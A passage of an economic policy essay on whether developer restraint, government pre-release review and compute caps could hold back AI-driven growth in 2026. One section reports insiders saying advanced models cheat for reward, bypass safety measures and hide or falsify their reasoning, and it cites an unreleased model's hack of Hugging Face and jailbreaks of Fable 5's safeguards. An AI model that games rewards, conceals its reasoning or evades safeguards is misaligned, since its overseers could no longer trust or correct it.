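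Vetted access reaches far fewer buyers, but its economic effect can extend well beyond them. Glasswing's first partners maintain software that much of the world relies on, and within two months they had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. Everyone who uses the repaired software benefits. Amazon Web Services, a cloud company that ran one of the access lists, gave priority to companies and open-source maintainers whose software serves hundreds of millions of people, according to its *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). Google's equivalent, described in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, favours defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services.

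This kind of restraint may even help growth, since Moll and Imas count damage from cyber incidents among the things that could prevent a boom. But Anthropic estimates that cybercrime now costs perhaps $500 billion a year, less than half a percent of gross world product. Even preventing all of it would add little compared with the general use of human-level AI. Glasswing gave its partners Mythos Preview for security work, so it did little to increase their other output.

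Blocking only selected abilities restricts AI use much less than withholding a whole model. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen each request to Fable 5, and when they detect a forbidden subject, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic found that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Even if the older model were no help, losing 5% of all AI use would reduce the productivity gain in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario from 14.4% to 13.7%.

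The number of sessions is probably a low measure of the harm to science, however. Anthropic's own protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of the drug design process about tenfold. At an outside laboratory using Fable 5, most biology requests would go to the weaker model. If advancing science is a bottleneck, as Restrepo suggests, a lasting block on biology could reduce the gain by far more than 5%. Anthropic promised to narrow the block as soon as it could and to let a few life scientists work without it.

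When a developer uses a model only internally, customers can't access it, but they may still get what it produces. Mills (2026) recounts in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Some people see a solution in the leading companies keeping their best models to themselves and selling products for business, science and mathematics.

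A developer could add a great deal to economic output without releasing its model, by using human-level AI to write software, design drugs and keep other firms' accounts. Its computing capacity would limit how much of this work it could do, as would other firms' reluctance to hand so much of their business to one supplier. Keeping the model in-house blocks growth only if the developer also declines to sell most of what the model can make.

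### Motives and costs

In all three cases, the developer's stated motive was fear of misuse, which usually weakens with time. A developer can release the model once it can block dangerous requests or once defenders have repaired their systems. The repairs take longer. In October, six months into Glasswing, Anthropic (2026) said finding flaws had become easier than ever but cyber risk had not yet fallen enough.

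A more ordinary reason to limit access is a shortage of computing capacity. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it included the model in subscriptions for two weeks, after which subscribers would have to pay separately to use it until Anthropic had enough capacity to include it again. Rationing by price harms the economy less than one would expect from the number of users it excludes, because the customers who gain most from the model are generally willing to pay most for it. The rationing also ends once the developer has enough chips.

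Developers could keep their models secret for longer to protect a valuable lead. Competitors can train a model on the answers of a better one, a practice called distillation, which Fable 5's classifiers are meant to detect. Competitors cannot distil a model they cannot query, so a developer has a reason to keep its best model private for as long as its lead lasts. Liability could also give developers a reason to withhold models. If courts make them pay for damage done with their models, a developer could owe far more for one harmful use than it earned from thousands of good ones.

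The loss of sales weighs against these motives, especially at the start, when no rival has anything as good. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens (the fragments of words that a model processes) and $125 per million output tokens. Two months later it was selling Fable 5 for $10 and $50. A model withheld for a year may lose most of its commercial value before it comes out.

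A developer that withholds a model can also lose customers to competitors. Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, observed that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had both come out in the days before Google announced that the public would have to wait for Argon. Blocking only a few abilities avoids most of this loss, because the developer can still sell the model for nearly everything else. Companies can probably keep up this form of restraint the longest, but it also does the least to hold back growth.

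### Models that staff think too dangerous to release

A developer can limit misuse by choosing its customers carefully, but this does not remove the danger of losing control, which comes from the model itself. On 24 November 2026 Mills reported for the news site Axios that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The report drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates.

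According to these sources, the models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. They described two problems. Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating to earn the reward, which can include bypassing safety measures. Researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch dangerous plans, but the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

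OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt it. It had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work. Some employees still feared that executives would put profits first.

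This is the best evidence that restraint could last much longer than it did with Mythos or Argon. Nobody knows when researchers will learn to control these models, so the delay could keep lengthening as capabilities improve. But the sources are anonymous, and their number does not show how common their view is. They also describe a debate about whether to stop releasing frontier models, and neither company has announced that it will stop.

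Anthropic's reply also shows why keeping a model in-house may not prevent loss of control. Unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If a model is dangerous because it may act against its developer's wishes, running it on the developer's own computers is also risky. A developer that took this fear seriously would limit training and internal use as well as sales. That would slow progress in capabilities as well as output, and might delay human-level AI itself.

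### When one developer's restraint holds

Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models. Either would earn r by being the only one to release, and each regards the resulting harm as equal to a loss of h. While its rival withholds, a developer does better to withhold too if h exceeds r. Once the rival has released, most of the harm will happen anyway, so withholding prevents little of it and still loses the developer sales.

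Developers that fear the harm from releasing their models more than they want the revenue can keep withholding them, but only while each trusts the others to do the same. Game theorists call this an assurance problem. If even one developer wants the revenue more than it fears the harm, trust is not enough, and somebody has to make release less profitable, for instance with fines.

The more developers there are, the harder it is to get all of them to withhold their models. If each of five developers has a 90% chance of withholding its models in a given year, independently of the rest, the chance that all five do so is 59%. The chance that they all do so for five years in a row is 7%. Real developers watch one another, so their decisions are not independent. One developer's restraint could encourage others to hold back, but one release could also prompt several more.

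A developer with a clear lead can withhold a model for a while without relying on rivals to do the same. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and warned that they might release them without safeguards. Gokaslan and Cohen needed about six months to copy GPT-2. On these figures, a leader acting alone could keep a capability out of the economy for six months to a year, after which a rival could supply it, perhaps as an open-weight model that no developer could withdraw. Anthropic began selling Fable 5 sooner than that.

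Google's handling of Argon suggests that some restraint spreads between rivals. Like Anthropic, Google gave cyber defenders access first and consulted the government. But giving defenders a short head start requires little sacrifice, and Google opened the model to everyone within two weeks.

Some people in the industry want to solve the assurance problem directly. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. Mills notes that Altman also praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits.

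Such statements help a little, because each company learns that its rivals say they would prefer a slower race. But they are weak evidence of what the rivals will do, since a company that intended to race would also gain by making them. The letter's request is more useful. With reliable tools for checking what other developers are training, a company could promise to hold back as long as the others did, and could find out if they stopped. Government support matters too, because competitors that agree to hold back their products may break competition law. Amodei has since proposed legislation, which would bind companies that do not want to slow down.

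However, the letter and the September statements are mainly about development, whereas the objection to explosive growth assumes that human-level AI already exists. Slower development would delay that AI and any growth it caused. It might even shorten the time companies withhold finished models, because safety researchers would have longer to prepare for each one.

### Progress that output does not show

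A model that customers cannot use can still write code, design experiments and help train its successor. Withholding it can therefore hold back economic output while capability keeps improving. Several years before the cases of 2026, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave a general reason to expect this gap between capability and output when he argued against using gross world product to measure AI progress.

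Kokotajlo pointed out that better AI leads to economic growth only after a delay. Other effects may come sooner. Kokotajlo was most concerned about a point of no return, after which people would have lost most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. The AI capabilities that could cause this need not be the ones that raise output, and they might take effect sooner. For example, AI that was very good at persuasion or hacking could change who held power long before it changed how much the world produced.

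Kokotajlo compared this with European colonialism but warned against relying heavily on the analogy. By 1700 European states ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world output did not begin to grow much faster until the nineteenth century. This single episode cannot show which effect of AI would come first. One reply to the argument is that AI products take much less time to develop than earlier inventions did, so output might respond within months. That reply is weaker when developers withhold their models, because the developers can then use them before customers can.

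Slow growth would therefore be poor evidence that AI had stopped improving, and growth could be very fast when the restraint ended. Suppose that AI would raise output by 20% a year if developers released every model as soon as it was ready, which is too slow to count as explosive. Instead, they withhold everything for three years while their models improve as before, and then release it all. If the economy caught up within two years, it would fit five years of gains into two and grow by 58% a year. If catching up took ten years, growth would average 27% a year. A temporary restraint could therefore cause explosive growth, unless firms were slow to adopt the new models.

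The calculation assumes that withholding does not slow research, which is unlikely to be true for long. Training better models takes enormous computing power, and developers pay for much of it with money from customers and investors who expect customers later. A company that kept its best models entirely to itself would have to persuade investors to keep funding it without sales. Otherwise it would have to sell what the models produced, which would raise economic output, or buy less computing power, which would slow its research.

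## Government review before release

A government can keep a model off the market even when its developer wants to sell it. Pre-release review is a government check, required by law or done by request, before a model becomes widely available. In June 2026 the US government set up a voluntary review, used a different legal power to force two Anthropic models offline, and then approved the first customers for a new OpenAI model. The public waited less than three weeks for either company's models.

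### The events of June 2026

On 2 June President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

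The order gave agencies 60 days to design the review. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government would help to choose. Taking part was voluntary, and the order did not authorise mandatory licensing. The law firm Fenwick noted in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that public release usually follows the partner phase, so the public could wait longer than 30 days.

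Ten days later, on 12 June, the government issued an export control directive without using this process. It ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the directive came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, three days after launching them. Its older models stayed on sale.

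The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same code.

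On 24 June Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the US government wanted the company's next model to go to a short list of partners first. Officials would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. The request came out of conversations with the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices. Stan describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch beforehand. Two days later, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) and gave about 20 customers access. The same day, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations.

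The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that Anthropic agreed in exchange to search for security problems and fix them, tell the government about malicious use, and work on standards for later models. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but interrupted harmless coding work more often. The company promised to give officials early access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to provide staff and computing power to help test them.

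GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July, after the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated it. Quartz (2026) reported that the commerce secretary, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director took part in the approval. Mythos 5 was still restricted to a small group of American organisations.

| Model | Government action | Began | Access widened | Wait |
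|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Export controls | 12 June | 1 July, to everyone | 19 days |
| Mythos 5 | Export controls | 12 June | 26 June, to some US organisations | 14 days |
| GPT-5.6 | Approval of each customer | 26 June | 9 July, to everyone | 13 days |

These delays cost the economy very little. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI's total contribution to American productivity was at most 0.4% in mid-2026. Americans lost only one company's newest model for 19 days, and losing all AI for that long would have reduced a year's output by at most about 0.02%.

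The June directive is better evidence of the government's power than of the economic effects of using it. In one evening, officials took a product used by hundreds of millions of people off the market without a new law, ten days after the president had promised a voluntary system. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advised developers to consider whether they needed to check users' nationality. Under a similar order, a developer that could check nationality would lose only its foreign users. American output would then suffer less, but roughly three quarters of gross world product comes from outside the United States.

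### The government's reasons and its critics

The government's stated concern was hacking, which had worried officials since Anthropic announced Mythos in April. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of technology advisers, blamed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the alarm. Amodei "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos", Sacks said, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Sacks granted that the warning had some truth in it.

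Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who has co-written a bipartisan AI bill, objected that officials were deciding company by company who could have the newest model, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and said that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the action against Anthropic had a factual basis. OpenAI complained that customer-by-customer approval kept the best tools from the people defending computer networks and should not become the long-term default.

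Another objection, more important for growth, is that review could amount to a ban. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic argued that every safeguard in the industry is open to narrow jailbreaks, the prompting tricks that get round a model's restrictions, and that recalling models over a single narrow jailbreak "would essentially halt all new model deployments" if applied across the industry. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so. But if perfect safeguards are impossible, a reviewer who demanded them would block every release, however short the official review.

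Neither company opposed review in principle. Anthropic wanted governments to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Altman described the talks over GPT-5.6 as a "collaborative back and forth" and thought companies with powerful models needed to be confident in their safety claims.

### Proposals for a binding law

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for a slowdown in September 2026, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined legislation in November. Developers would have to assess a new frontier model's risks each time they began to train it or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test it, and independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee. The government could block training and internal use as well as commercial releases.

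The outline includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. A developer with a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

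Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees. Lifland (2026), writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports most of the outline but thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, probably by international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate a deal with China.

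In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be regulating itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race it wants to slow. A leading developer is unlikely to propose a rule that would permanently keep its own best product off the market, and Amodei's outline contains no such rule. But the outline would give the government powers that a less friendly administration could use to block a release permanently.

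One dispute in Congress is over what a federal law would do to state laws. The law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan discussion draft, released around the time of the June order, that would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily override certain state laws. New York and California already regulate frontier models. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants developers to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they complied with the law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points. Under those terms, a model that passed federal review might still not be released, because a state could forbid it or the developer could fear being sued.

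Binding rules became more likely in November, when Democrats who stress the need to regulate AI won control of Congress. Until then, President Trump had encouraged the companies to police themselves, though he has said he is open to more guardrails (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

The lawsuit Swenson reported on asks for much more than review. On 12 November, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new AI models. The nonprofits sued under California's Unfair Competition Law and claim that the companies' unlawful business practices include recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier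 AI* (2026). A day after the filing, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

An order of this kind would have no built-in end date, unlike a 30-day review or a 90-day wait. If a court granted it before anyone had released human-level AI, it could hold back explosive growth for as long as it lasted, at least from these five companies. But it would leave existing models on sale, so if human-level AI were already among them, the order would only stop it from getting better.

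### Rules in Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act lets developers release a model without waiting for approval. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce the most serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can later restrict the model or require the developer to withdraw or recall it. The Act adds paperwork before a release, but the Commission could block growth mainly by acting afterwards.

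Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The review covers political content as well as safety. Hundreds of services have passed, so mandatory approval does not by itself stop developers from releasing models quickly. The rules also exempt organisations that use generative AI without offering it to the public. A Chinese manufacturer could therefore increase its output by running its offices and factories with a model that no regulator had cleared for public use.

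### What a fixed wait does to growth

Suppose that output would follow some path Y(t) if developers released every model as soon as it was ready. If the government holds each finished model for a period d, and developers keep improving their models meanwhile, output follows the same path later:

Y(t − d)

Growth is as fast as before, but output at any given date is lower than it would have been, and the gap is wider when growth is faster.

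| Wait before release | Output lower by, if growth is 10% a year | Output lower by, if growth is 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.8% | 2% |
| 90 days | 2% | 6% |
| 1 year | 9% | 23% |
| 5 years | 38% | 73% |

The table slightly exaggerates the loss because it attributes all growth to AI. At 30% growth, a 90-day wait costs the world about 6% of its output every year, twice what the world economy now gains in a typical year. But growth is still explosive, and even a five-year wait only postpones it by five years.

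If the government then abolished the review, customers would get all the waiting models at once. With a 90-day wait and 30% annual growth, catching up would raise output by about 7% on top of ordinary growth. This gain would probably take a year or more to arrive, since firms need time to adopt new models.

### What a wait between generations does

The arithmetic changes if the wait prevents developers from using a new model in their own research. Suppose that each generation of models takes six months to build and helps to build the next. If developers have to wait three months before using each new model, a generation takes nine months instead of six, and the pace of progress falls by a third. In general, if a generation takes T to build and the wait is w, the pace falls to

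T / (T + w)

of what it would have been. A wait of fixed length therefore slows progress more when the generations themselves are short.

| Wait | Fall in pace if a generation takes 6 months | If it takes 3 months | If it takes 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 7% | 13% | 32% |
| 60 days | 25% | 40% | 67% |
| 90 days | 33% | 50% | 75% |

This is why Amodei can call the wait a speed limit. A 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, however quickly AI learned to build its successor. A two-week wait would allow 26, which would barely limit the pace.

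A slower pace can reduce growth as well as delay it. Suppose two new generations of AI would otherwise appear each year, each raising output by 14%, so that the economy would grow 30% a year. A three-month wait after each generation would cut growth to 19%, which is very fast but no longer explosive. Cutting it to 5% would take a wait of about 26 months. But if AI could build a new generation every month and each still raised output by 14%, growth would be 48% a year even with the three-month wait. Whether the proposed speed limit would prevent explosive growth therefore depends on how fast AI would otherwise improve, which nobody knows.

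The simple formula assumes that research stops during the wait, but the developer could continue using its previous model, and its human researchers would keep working. The AI Futures Project's simulations give much shorter delays. Lifland assumes that a wait of 60 to 90 days begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which is stricter than Amodei's proposal.

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
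|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians of wide distributions, and they depend on the group's model of how AI speeds up research. If they are roughly right, the proposed law would delay explosive growth by less than half a year. Once output was growing by 30% a year, it would be 7% to 10% lower at any given date than without the law. Anthropic's six-week training delay matters even less, because the company's other research continues. In Lifland's model, the training delay sets back dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is somewhat too low.

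Lifting a wait between generations would not restore the lost progress as quickly as lifting a wait before release, because developers would still have to build the next models. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, which uses limits on training compute as its example, restricting progress leads to a later burst only if progress can catch up to where it would have been and either the policy ends suddenly or developers evade it. When a wait between generations ended, researchers might have plenty of untested ideas or cheaper chips, which would help them make up part of the lost time.

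### What would turn review into a block

Once reviewers have approved a model that can do most human work, slowing the arrival of new models is not enough to block explosive growth, because firms could run more copies of the approved one. Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation about digital workers shows how this could produce explosive growth without further technological progress, provided the workers were cheap enough and could also do physical work. To block such growth by review alone, a government would have to refuse the first model that made it possible and every comparable model after it, for decades.

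It could do this openly, by setting a capability limit that no model may exceed, or it could set a standard that developers cannot meet. Complete resistance to jailbreaks would be one such standard, if Anthropic is right about the technology. Another might be proof that a model will never act against its developer's wishes. Requiring that proof has more support among people who fear losing control of AI, and a government could defend it as an ordinary safety rule. The block would last until researchers could supply the proof.

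How long a review can delay a release also depends on what happens when the agency misses its deadline. If the developer may release its model after 30 days without an answer, a slow agency can delay the release by at most 30 days. If the developer needs written approval, the agency can block the model by doing nothing. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes political institutions as very slow.

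A shortage of reviewers can turn a fixed wait into a growing one. If an agency can review 12 models a year and developers submit 15, the queue grows by three models a year, and the newest approved model falls about ten weeks further behind the newest submission each year. Approved models would improve at four fifths of the pace of submitted ones. To cut growth from 30% to 5% in this way, the agency would have to review fewer than one in five of the models submitted and never skip ahead to the best models in the queue. Any agency under pressure to approve useful products would surely skip ahead.

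Reviewers would also have to control internal deployment, which is a developer's own use of a model it has not released, because the developer could still sell what the model produced. The June order applied only to access before release, and China's rules exempt use that does not involve a public service. But Amodei's outline gives the government power over internal use, so a law based on it could block much more than the systems now in force.

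Keeping such a block in place would become harder as the economy came to rely on AI. The government withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost no loss of national output, yet it reversed the decision within three weeks. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030, AI accounts for about a quarter of American output, and recalling every model would cause a depression. Refusing a model before anyone has used it is easier, because the people who would benefit do not yet know that they would. A serious attack or accident could also make the public willing to accept a much larger economic loss. A lasting block is therefore most likely if it begins before human-level AI is on sale, or just after such an event.

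## Limits on computing power, electricity and data

Restricting the inputs to AI is simpler than deciding which models to refuse, because a government only has to find the inputs rather than judge what each model can do. The main inputs are also hard to hide. Training a leading model can take tens of thousands of linked chips in a single data centre, according to Carollo and colleagues. Erdil and Besiroglu think this large physical footprint makes AI easier to regulate.

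Chips also determine how much work AI can do once someone has built it:

N = H × q

The number of digital workers (N) equals the number of chips running models (H) times the number of workers each chip can support (q). Limits on data centres and electricity restrict H. Limits on training compute and training data affect how good the models are, so they could delay human-level AI but would do little to limit output once it arrived.

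### Caps on training compute

A training cap would forbid developers from using more than a set number of operations to train a model, or require a licence to do so. Erdil and Besiroglu think a government could enforce a limit on training runs above about 10^27 operations for some time, because runs that large need so much hardware.

The thresholds now in law are much weaker. California's SB 53, which the state's attorney general enforces, covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Their developers must report serious safety incidents, and the largest developers must also publish safety plans. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 operations. Neither law prohibits training a larger model.

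A real cap would slow AI progress without stopping it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. On this scale the leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. To separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more computing, Ho and colleagues used the formula

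C = k log F + b

C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from families of models that share a training recipe and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

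If training compute were fixed, capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year, a little over half the observed pace, so progress that would otherwise take five years would take about nine. This estimate is very uncertain. Its full range is 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, which means the same progress could take anywhere from 5.5 to 27 years.

### How a fixed cap weakens

If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, then three years after a fixed cap on training compute begins, a developer that obeys it can train a model that would have needed 216 times as much compute at the start.

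| Yearly gain in efficiency | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 | 27 | 243 |
| 6 times | 6 | 216 | 7,776 |
| 9 times | 9 | 729 | 59,049 |

Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate of threefold gains. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is a sixfold gain each year, but it comes from only three families of models, all made by Meta, which give a range from no gain to a fiftyfold gain. They get ninefold gains when they follow the models with the most efficient algorithms instead of the most capable models.

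A cap of 10^26 operations would have to fall to about 5 × 10^23 after three years of sixfold annual gains in efficiency to stay equally strict. OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 operations to train GPT-3 in 2020. At the hardware prices behind Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of $15,000 for a digital worker, a training run of 10^26 operations costs $50 million. After three years, training an equally capable model would cost about $230,000, which thousands of companies and universities could afford. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly concludes that inspectors would have to monitor a growing share of the world's hardware or start with a very large share.

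The human brain suggests how far the computing needed for human-level AI could fall. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, or about 10^24 in its first thirty years, which is a hundredth of California's threshold. They expect the first AI systems that can replace people to need far more than that, but see no reason why the requirement couldn't eventually fall to the brain's level or below. If it did, enforcing a cap would take surveillance on a scale nobody has attempted.

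A cap might also slow the gains in efficiency. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many new algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In an invented example, a technique makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. Developers under a cap would lose any gains that appear only above it, so the figure of 216 may be too high. But much of the research consists of small experimental runs, which a cap on large runs would not restrict.

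### Anthropic's figures for 2026

By late 2026, some powerful models fell below the main American threshold of 10^26 training operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. If governments had capped training at 10^26 operations in January, most of the year's Claude models would still have been legal.

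Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that regulation did not cover the hack of Hugging Face because it relied on this threshold alone, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25. The company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so the change might newly cover more of its models than of theirs. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, though, a tenfold cut offsets only about 15 months of progress. McCandlish also wants rules to take account of what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

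The disclosure alarmed some supporters of international agreements that would rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, feared that unmonitored computing could become dangerous much sooner than the designers of such agreements had assumed. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" did not rule out the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. Nesov guessed that Fable 5 used 3 × 10^26, and thought that matching it would take 10^26 even with methods three times as efficient. If that guess is right, a cap could still keep the best models out of reach for a year or two.

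OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its developer trains it further for particular tasks. Developers would promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Better algorithms would not weaken these limits, because loss measures the result of training rather than the resources used. But Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and solve science problems. A developer could stay within the limit and still make its model much more useful. Regulators would also need access to the developer's own measurements, which are harder for outsiders to check than a building full of chips.

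### Copyright limits on training data

Copyright owners can restrict training by suing developers that copy their work without permission. On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld a ruling against ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that had used material derived from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, to build a rival search tool. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls the decision the first American appeals ruling on whether training AI on copyrighted work can be fair use, the exception that allows some unlicensed copying.

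The ruling holds that copyright can protect Westlaw's headnotes, which are its editors' short summaries of legal points, and that ROSS's use of them was not fair use. This settles both points for federal courts in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's handling of merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways.

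The ruling does not settle whether developers may train chatbots on copyrighted books and articles. The judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports, though lawyers expect other litigants to test the ruling's reasoning almost immediately. Courts elsewhere need not follow the ruling. In June 2025 two federal judges in California had ruled that Anthropic and Meta made fair use of books in training, although one of them thought such copying would often be illegal.

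Even if developers lost broadly in court over training data, the main effect would probably be to raise their costs, not to slow growth. If courts made them pay $50 billion a year for the data, that would add about 5% to capital spending on AI, which is approaching $1 trillion a year according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The largest developers would survive the added cost, though small ones might not.

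Copyright could delay growth more seriously if courts banned unlicensed training or ordered developers to destroy existing models. American law allows courts to order the destruction of infringing copies. Developers would then have to retrain on licensed or public-domain text. People learn their jobs from far less text than today's models use, so a shortage of data might not prevent human-level AI. Lawsuits are also slow. Thomson Reuters sued ROSS in 2020, and ROSS had closed long before the appeals court ruled.

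### Limiting research or limiting use

A government could limit how much computing power developers use for research, so that more of it serves customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a proposal from the AI Futures Project, gives the example of a developer that uses 64% of its computing power to make models more capable and 19% to serve customers. Under the proposal, those shares would change to 19% and 51%. Developers would publish their shares regularly, and independent auditors would check them.

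Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, by about a year. In their example, customers would have 2.7 times as much computing power in the meantime. If human-level AI already existed, this rule would raise output at first, because chips that had been running experiments could run digital workers instead. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) also favours slowing research while continuing to use AI.

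If a government capped only customer use, developers could use their spare chips for research, so models would improve faster while the economy got less work out of them. To slow both research and customer use, a government would have to limit the total stock of chips, for instance by requiring a licence to operate more than a certain amount of computing power. Neither the United States nor the European Union has such a limit.

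### How many workers the world's chips could run

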